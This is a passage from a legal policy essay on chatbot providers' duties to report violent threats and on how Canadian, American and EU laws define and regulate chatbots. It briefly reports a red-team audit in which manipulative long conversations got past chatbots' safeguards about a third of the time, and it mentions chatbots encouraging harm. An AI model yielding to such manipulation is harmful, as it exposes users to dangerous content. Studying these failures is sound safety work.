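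The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it began reviewing chats. American courts sometimes hold people liable for carelessly performing a protective task they volunteered for, usually when they made the danger worse or others relied on them. Banning the account probably didn't make Van Rootselaar more dangerous. A practical objection is that if reviewing chats creates the duty, a company could lower its legal risk by not reviewing them.

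Courts may reach these questions through other cases. OpenAI makes the same argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A California suit is closer to *Tarasoff* because it involves identifiable people. A woman says that OpenAI had once deactivated her stalker's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and failed to warn the people he named in his chats, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports.

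### Permission without a duty in Canada

Canadians generally have no duty to report a crime they hear about, with treason as an exception. When OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, no statute required it to tell the RCMP.

No privacy law clearly prevented disclosure either. The federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, as long as it then tells the person the information is about. The company may also report information to the authorities on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit.

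In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada considered what danger justifies breaking a confidence. A psychiatrist hired by a defence lawyer had learned that the accused planned to kidnap, rape and kill sex workers in Vancouver, and wanted to tell the authorities. The Court allowed him to, even though solicitor-client privilege, one of the strongest protections in Canadian law, covered the information. It asked whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent. By "imminent" it meant that the threat created a sense of urgency, even if the harm might come later. OpenAI seems to have used a narrower meaning in June 2025. The Court did not decide whether the psychiatrist had to disclose what he knew.

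If the Tumbler Ridge suits move to British Columbia, the plaintiffs will have to persuade a Canadian judge to recognise a new duty. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty of care to a teenager whom a drunken guest injured on the road. It distinguished them from businesses such as taverns, which profit from serving the public and take on some responsibility for the risks. A chatbot company might fit that description, though a dangerous user may be harder to recognise than a drunk customer.

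Canada's Parliament passed a statute in 2011 that requires anyone who provides an internet service to the public to notify the police if they have reasonable grounds to believe that somebody has used the service for a child pornography offence. As in the United States, the provider need not search for such material. The statute covers internet access, email and "Internet content hosting," so a chatbot provider is bound only if storing prompts makes it a host. If it does, the duty is broader than the American one, because Canada's criminal definition of child pornography includes some written material, which could cover a story that a model wrote at a user's request.

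A bill that died in January 2025 would have clarified which services the statute covers and required those services to keep related data for a year instead of 21 days. The government proposed similar changes in Bill C-16 in December 2025.

Neither of the government's main online bills of 2026 would make a provider report a threat. Bill C-22, the lawful access bill, does not address the question, as Global News' *AI regulation and Canadians’ privacy in wake of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) noted when the government introduced it. Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act, addresses it indirectly by requiring the chatbot companies it covers to send a plan to a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. The plan must include any criteria and processes they have for escalating chats to the RCMP when somebody may kill or seriously injure another person. A company with no such process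 could apparently write that it has none. The bill was still before Parliament in late 2026 and was unlikely to become law before the end of the year, according to Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada*.

The clause is modest, but it would let the regulator compare companies' criteria and see if one company was far out of line. At present each company sets its own threshold, and OpenAI changed its threshold after eight people had died. The plan could also help plaintiffs if they obtained it, since a company that ignored its own written test would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

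### The European duty on hosts

The Digital Services Act goes furthest in requiring reports. Under Article 18, a hosting service that becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime threatening somebody's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities of the EU country concerned, even if the crime is only likely to happen. It must hand over all the relevant information it has. If it can't tell which country is concerned, it can report to Europol, the EU's police agency.

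If Van Rootselaar had lived in Germany, Article 18 would probably have required OpenAI to report the case in June 2025, provided that ChatGPT is a hosting service. Staff who debate whether to call the police presumably have the suspicion that the article requires, and the danger need not be imminent. OpenAI's own test sets a higher threshold for reporting, so a host that applied it in Europe could break the law.

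Article 18 does not bind search engines as such, so the Commission's decision to designate ChatGPT as one doesn't settle whether the article applies. The provider would have a duty to report if, as Lorente and Gardhouse argue, it hosts its users' prompts. A company could hardly claim a host's exemption from liability for those prompts and then deny a host's duty to report them. It might prefer to give up both, since the exemption is of little use for prompts that nobody else reads.

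Article 18 also leaves unclear when a company "becomes aware." A company is clearly aware once an employee has read the plan for Saturday. If a filter flagged the message and nobody opened it, the company could say that it knew nothing. The DSA does not let governments impose general monitoring, and its preamble rules out using Article 18 as a basis for profiling users to detect crimes. A host that looks at less will therefore have less to report, and American law creates the same incentive. The public will not easily learn how often companies use Article 18, because the DSA does not require hosts to count these reports in their yearly transparency reports.

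The EU has separate rules on child abuse material, but they have hardly affected chatbots. EU law protects the confidentiality of messages, so in 2021 lawmakers passed a temporary exception that let email and messaging services keep scanning voluntarily for such material. In 2024 they extended it to April 3, 2026. The exception mattered for chatbots at most in group chats, because a chatbot provider is itself the recipient of a prompt. The Commission's 2022 proposal for permanent rules also covered hosting services, so its effect on chatbots would again depend on whether they count as hosting services.

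### Where to set the threshold

The strongest argument for a legal threshold is that companies already make these decisions without one. Taylor Owen, who directs McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy and advises the government on online harms, says monitoring is already happening and "we just don't know how and by whom" or on what terms. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects that the only people looking at safety systems are those who profit from them.

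Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, supports including chatbots in online safety law but recognizes that the drafting would be hard. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she says that police should hear about a real concern for people's safety "even if it's not imminent," but that a duty to report every suspicion is "just not workable." She expects a legal standard would not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. Canada considered a reporting duty in 2021 and dropped it after heavy criticism.

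Arithmetic supports her caution. Suppose ten out of ten million users are planning serious violence. A review process that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users would report nine dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones to the police. Many of the harmless ones would be novelists, angry teenagers or people with intrusive thoughts. Careful human review can make the error rate much lower, but it requires reviewers to read more private conversations.

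A false report can also seriously harm the person reported. The Brazilian case concerned a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before a conditional release, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. The lawyer also says OpenAI gave investigators his prompts without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police received only the user's half of the conversation. A sentence that looks like a plan might be an answer to the chatbot's question or part of a story it had proposed. Any reporting law should require companies to include the surrounding replies, even though these may embarrass them.

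A legal duty to report would stop some people from confiding in chatbots. Someone with violent thoughts may benefit from asking a chatbot how to deal with them, but might not ask for fear of a police visit. It's hard to know how many people would be deterred. OpenAI already states in its published policy that it refers people to the police, and users keep using the service, but a widely publicised legal duty might affect them differently.

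Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, objects to police access without a warrant in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, written for the Epoch Times. He argues that vague duties and fines of up to 3 percent of global revenue would push companies to report doubtful cases, giving police conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. This overstates the effect of the escalation clause, which requires a company to describe its process and does not punish it for making few reports. The concern about a routine flow of chats to police is sounder. In 2017 the Ontario Court of Appeal held that police had carried out an unconstitutional search when an electricity company regularly shared customers' usage data with them under an informal arrangement. A company with a standing arrangement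 to share chats with police is in a different position from a citizen who reports one frightening message.

A law could reduce the problem by limiting what the first report contains. A provider might have to send the user's identity, the threatening passage and enough of the conversation to make sense of it, and the police would need a warrant for the rest of the account. Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative MP, has proposed a related bill under which a judge, not a government body, would decide on access to personal information. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner, doubts that any such limit would last, because she thinks governments that can demand personal information always find a reason to want more.

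Her warning is fair, but leaving the choice to companies doesn't keep conversations private either. OpenAI made 200 referrals in a single quarter. A narrow duty would be better than the present arrangement. It could apply once a trained person has read the exchange and believes that the user may well kill or seriously injure somebody, and that the threat is urgent in the broad sense used in *Smith v. Jones*. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's investigators had reached that point in June 2025, which the company disputes. Even with a legal threshold, somebody would still have had to make that judgment from a chat log.

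## What happens when lawmakers define chatbots as a category of their own?

In early 2026, the Canadian government was preparing to bring back Bill C-63, an online safety bill designed for social media that the previous Parliament had never passed. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, ministers had to decide whether to extend it to chatbots, write separate legislation, or wait.

### Private chats and public posts

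In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist opposed extending Bill C-63 to chatbots. Geist explained that the bill covered websites whose main purpose was communication among users because its drafters worried about harmful posts reaching large audiences. Normally, only the company sees a prompt. The bill also exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, and the justice department cited both limits when it defended the bill under the Charter of Rights. Geist saw little difference between typing something to a chatbot and typing it in an email or search query, and therefore argued that covering chatbots would mean giving up those protections. Geist preferred a separate law requiring companies to disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

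Taylor Owen and a McGill colleague, Helen Hayes, wanted the bill to cover chatbots at once. In a memo to two ministers, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) argued that the old bill's main tools would work for chatbots too. These included risk assessments, published plans for reducing the risks, and an independent regulator. They wrote that if Canada had already had such a regulator, the government would have known how OpenAI decided when to call the police, instead of having to learn it from the *Wall Street Journal*.

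Both sides opposed making companies report private conversations to the police, and both wanted more disclosure. They differed mainly on whether a private exchange with a company's software deserves the same protection as one with a friend. Geist's comparison with email works well for the user's prompts but less well for the replies, because they come from a product that a company sells rather than from another person. A regulator can test how a model would answer a suicidal teenager without reading any real teenager's chats.

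In March, The Logic (2026) reported that the government might leave chatbots out of the bill to pass it faster and let cabinet regulate them later. Members of the government's expert panel objected. Lianna McDonald, who runs the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, called leaving chatbots out "short-sighted," according to rdnewsnow's *Online harms bill should cover AI chatbots* (2026).

Just before the government tabled the new bill, Owen (2026) suggested in *Four things to watch out for in the Online Harms Act 2.0* that chatbots should fall under the same law as platforms but have separate duties, because they generate harmful content instead of distributing it. The government's bill takes roughly this approach.

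### What Bill C-34 would cover

Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. Its main part would enact a Digital Safety Act with separate divisions for social media, chatbots and other online services. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes the bill as going further than most existing laws in treating chatbots as a separate class.

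Under Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an AI system must meet five conditions to be a "chatbot service." It must communicate over the internet and be available to the public in Canada through a website or application. It must answer users in a conversational, humanlike way, with responses that neither its developer nor its operator has fully predetermined. It must also be "capable of being used" over several interactions to simulate a sustained, humanlike relationship, such as friendship, romance or therapy.

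The condition about predetermined responses excludes bots that only play back scripted answers. The bill also treats replies as the service's own content, so nobody has to decide whether they are someone else's, a question that has troubled courts in the other categories.

A chatbot service that meets the definition has duties only if it is "regulated". It becomes regulated if it has at least the number of users that cabinet sets, or if cabinet designates a smaller service because it poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada. Cabinet can also decide how to count users and can exclude systems that exclusively serve a purpose it specifies. It has not yet set a threshold or listed any excluded purposes.

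### Duties for chatbots and duties for social media

The operator of a regulated chatbot would have to take adequate measures against the risk that the service will communicate harmful content to a user. The bill defines seven kinds of harmful content, including content that incites violence, content that induces a child to self-harm, and sexual images shared without consent.

The operator must also reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human, or poses as a doctor or lawyer and gives advice that a user might rely on. The same duty covers the risk that it encourages suicide or violence, or manipulates users into an emotional attachment that may lead them to withdraw from other people.

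The strictest duty applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone. The service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a suitable crisis service where a human is available at that moment.

Operators would also have to publish user guidelines, let users flag problems, name a contact person and submit a digital safety plan to the new regulator. Like every regulated service, a chatbot would need any child-protection features the regulations require, and age checks if it is likely to give access to pornography.

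Social media companies would have several duties that chatbot operators would not:

- keep people under 16 from having accounts, if cabinet names the service and the regulator grants no exemption;
- block child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, normally within 24 hours of finding them or of a user's flag;
- label some synthetic content, and harmful content that automated accounts have spread;
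- give users tools to block each other;
- preserve violent or terrorist content for a year after removing it.

Most of these duties make sense only where users post to each other, though this is debatable for the takedown duty. If Grok made a fake nude of the neighbour in a private chat, its operator would have to show that it had taken adequate measures against such images. The neighbour could report the image to the regulator, but could not use the complaint process that lets the regulator order a social network to remove an image.

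Some protections for companies and users are also missing from the chatbot division. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the commentator arcanistzed (2026) points out that the bill lists factors for judging whether a social network's measures are adequate, such as its size and technical and financial capacity, but lists none for chatbots. The bill also states that the main duty on social networks doesn't require measures that unreasonably limit users' expression. The chatbot duties have no matching clause, although the regulator must consider free expression when it writes rules and guidelines.

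In other places the borrowed wording fits chatbots poorly. Content counts as bullying a child only if it is reasonable to suspect that the purpose of communicating it is to threaten, intimidate or humiliate the child. A person who posts an insult has a purpose, but it is hard to say whose purpose a regulator should look for when a model writes something cruel to a 12-year-old.

### The neighbour under Bill C-34

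The bill would not cover the invented arson charge, because a false accusation against an adult is not among its seven kinds of harmful content. Sookman (2026) notes in *Canada's Bill C-34* that the bill also does not create a general right to sue over online harms. The neighbour would still have to rely on defamation law.

The plan for Saturday would trigger the crisis duty, so the chatbot would have to stop and refer the user to a person who could help, but nobody would have to warn the neighbour. The regulator would have to issue non-binding guidelines on when companies should alert the police.

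Neilson objects in the Epoch Times that a company can't find such statements without monitoring every conversation. That is true, but large providers' filters already monitor every conversation, and detection by software intrudes little more if the company uses the result only to change the reply.

The intrusion comes from the records companies must keep. Bill C-34 would require operators to keep all records needed to show whether they are complying, subject to regulations. A company might therefore keep a record that a particular user had talked about suicide, which the police could then seek with a warrant. Unlike the retention power in Bill C-22, this clause does not exempt the content of conversations, and the regulations should add this exemption.

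The bill's clause that operators need not proactively search for harmful content doesn't help much here, because a user's suicidal statement is not "harmful content" as the bill defines it. The exemption for private messages covers social media and other online services, but not chatbots. Friends who write to each other in a ChatGPT group chat would therefore be using a regulated service, and a threat from one of them could require the chatbot to interrupt.

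### Penalties and progress

The regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3 percent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. Each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation, and due diligence would be a defence. Disobeying the Commission's orders or misleading it would be an offence, with a fine of up to $20 million or 5 percent of revenue. Geist (2026) notes in *Everything All At Once* that the maximum penalties are roughly half those in Bill C-63.

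The bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee in December 2026. On December 1, Miller told reporters that the government was open to "reasonable" amendments (Karadeglija 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). He has also floated adding video game platforms (Collins 2026, *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms*). In June he had defended leaving them out, arguing in part that covering them would intrude on private messaging.

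*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (Law, 2026) reports that only one day of public testimony remained as of December 5 and that the committee will turn to amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so Miller can decide which changes pass. Law's account of the hearings is mostly about the under-16 ban and the definition of hate speech, so the chatbot definition may well remain unchanged.

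An opposition MP told the House that even then, by the government's estimate, setting up the regulator and issuing its first rules would take 12 to 18 months or more (quoted in Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). Cabinet would also choose when each part of the law took effect.

### American companion laws

American states have mostly regulated a narrower category, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025, and California's SB 243 on January 1, 2026. Sookman lists Maine, Washington and Wyoming among the other states with laws on AI that can promote self-harm.

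California defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs," including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The law exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. It also exempts video game characters whose replies are limited to the game, and smart speaker voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship with the user.

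California's companion chatbot law requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators can't run a companion chatbot without a protocol for handling suicidal statements, which must include referring the user to a crisis service. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. The law's extra protections for minors depend on what the operator knows, and it does not have to check users' ages, although Owen and Hayes describe the law as requiring age verification. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

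Under the California law, anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Bereaved parents could therefore use it alongside a product liability claim like the Raines'. Canada's bill has no equivalent provision.

New York defines AI companions by design rather than capability. The term covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations to personalise later ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. A system must meet all three criteria. The law exempts customer service bots and systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal statements and must remind users, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human.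 The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Adam Raine confided in ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents as a general assistant. California's "capable" test probably covers ChatGPT, because people plainly can use it to meet social needs. Under New York's "designed" test, OpenAI could argue that it designs and markets the product mainly to help people work and learn. A design test gives companies more certainty, but it also lets them influence whether they are covered through their marketing.

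Congress has considered going further. The GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. It defines an "AI chatbot" as nearly any service that accepts open-ended input and generates its own responses, unless it can only discuss a narrow subject. An "AI companion" is a chatbot designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. As introduced, the bill would make companies verify the age of every chatbot user, including adults who only want a recipe. Another 2025 Senate bill, the CHAT Act, would let minors use companions with a parent's consent.

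### The European Union's roles

The EU's AI Act does not define chatbots and assigns most duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system in the course of its work. A company that builds a general-purpose model has separate duties as that model's provider.

Since August 2, 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. According to the Act's preamble, providers should take account of children and people with disabilities if the system is also meant for them. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

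This duty is far lighter than Canada's or California's. It does not require a chatbot to do anything when a user mentions suicide, although the Act separately bans AI systems that cause significant harm through manipulation or by exploiting a person's age. The AI Act also does not change the DSA's liability exemptions, so calling a company a "provider" doesn't settle whether it is liable for a false reply.

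### Five services

The table applies each definition to five services. A "yes" under Bill C-34 means the service fits the definition, but it would have duties only if it also had enough users or were designated.

| Service | Canada, Bill C-34 | California | New York | GUARD Act, as introduced | EU duty to disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Yes, unless regulations exclude it | Probably | Doubtful | Chatbot; companion arguable | Yes, unless obvious |
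| Companion app | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it has all three features | Companion | Yes, unless obvious |
| Airline's help bot | Probably not | No | No | Probably neither | Yes, unless obvious |
| AI search summary | Probably not | No | No | Probably a chatbot | Arguable |
| Talking toy | Unclear | Probably, if it keeps up a relationship | Yes, if it has all three features | Probably a companion | Yes |

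In Canada, the dispute is over general assistants. Geist accepts most of the chatbot duties as reasonable but objects that the word "capable" makes the bill cover any assistant that remembers past sessions, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. His reading seems right, but the broad coverage is less clearly a fault, since the conversations that prompted the bill took place on a general assistant. The better objection is that the bill lets cabinet decide the exceptions. California put its exceptions in the statute, so an airline there can already read them.

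The airline's bot could even fall within the Canadian definition by accident. If it runs on a large general model with loose instructions, a lonely customer might keep up a friendship with it over several visits, and the definition requires only that the system be capable of that. Good filters would probably keep the bot outside the definition, which at least gives airlines a sensible incentive to use them.

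AI search summaries mostly fall outside these definitions, although they have led to many of the libel suits described earlier. They give a single answer, retain little information and don't simulate friendship. Canada's residual category of "online services" also excludes sites whose primary purpose is to provide search results. But that exclusion doesn't apply to the chatbot category, so a search engine that added a conversational assistant with a memory could still come under Bill C-34. In Europe, if the disclosure duty applies to these summaries, a label reading "AI Overview" probably satisfies it.

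A definition can miss an obvious risk, such as a talking toy. A plush bear that chats through a language model and remembers a child's secrets can simulate friendship better than most websites. But the Canadian definition requires the system to be available on a website or through an application, and arcanistzed doubts that it clearly covers a user who talks to a device. If parents set up the bear with a phone app, a regulator could argue that it is available through an application. It would be easier to add the word "device" while the bill is still in committee.

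### When one company builds the model and another offers it

Canada, California and New York put duties on whoever offers the service to the public. If the estate agent's assistant met one of these definitions, the estate agent would be the operator, and the company that trained the model would have no duties for that service unless it also helped to run it. The GUARD Act would similarly cover anyone who makes a chatbot available to people in the United States.

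Owen defends this approach with the phrase "regulate the harness, not the model." The harness is the app, instructions and filters around the model, and regulating it does not restrict research. The approach also suits Canada because foreign companies train most of the models Canadians use.

The *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), from Owen's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill, both supports and complicates this. In May and June 2026, the researchers tested four popular consumer chatbots with long, manipulative conversations about the harms in the bill, and about one attack in three succeeded. One product refused a particular attack almost every time, while another complied about two times in three. Claude's protection was mostly in the model itself, while Meta's was in a separate filter that blocked the conversation. A small company that licensed a model through a developer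 interface got little protection with it.

Under the bill, an operator can be responsible for a weakness that it can't repair. It can change the model's instructions, add filters or switch to another model, but it usually can't retrain the one it has. arcanistzed suggests requiring the regulator to consider how much control an operator has over the model. That would be fair to small firms, but it could also leave nobody responsible, because the operator could truthfully blame a flaw in the model it bought, and the model's developer has no duties under the bill for services that others run.

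The AI Act deals with this better, at least on paper. The estate agent that commissions an assistant and offers it under its own name is probably the provider of that system and must make sure visitors know it is an AI. If the estate agent subscribes to another firm's finished product, that firm is more likely to be the provider and the estate agent only a deployer. In both cases, the developer of the underlying model must tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. A Canadian rule requiring model developers to tell operators about known weaknesses would fill part of the gap without regulating how anyone trains a model.

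### A category that fits for now

The main advantage of a separate category is that it is based on what a chatbot does, so regulators can address issues that the older categories barely touch, such as whether the software claims to be a therapist. Social media law would not have produced Canada's crisis duty, because a social network doesn't itself converse with its users.

The drawback is that the definition describes the products of one period. The definition in Bill C-34 is based on an app, a conversation and something like a relationship. An AI agent that reads a user's email and pays bills may hardly converse at all, and a voice assistant in a pair of glasses might not count as an application. General assistants have gained memory and can now sustain a relationship, so the Canadian and Californian tests have come to cover much more than companion apps.

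Another drawback is that the categories overlap. If Grok posts something harmful in reply to a user on X, Canada's regulator could treat it as content on a social network, as a chatbot's communication, or as both. The operator would owe a separate safety plan for each service. In Europe, OpenAI has the AI Act's disclosure duty as well as the search engine duties that come with ChatGPT's designation. These duties don't contradict each other, but a company will need lawyers to work out which apply to a given sentence, and large companies can afford more of them.

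Lawmakers could reduce both problems by using the category only for safety duties and leaving liability for individual replies to courts. Bill C-34 mostly does this already. Lawmakers could also define the category by how a system interacts with people, whatever device it runs on, and list the exceptions in the statute. A company deciding today whether to offer a chatbot in Canada cannot tell whether the bill would apply to it, though leaving some details to regulations is reasonable because they are quicker to change than statutes.
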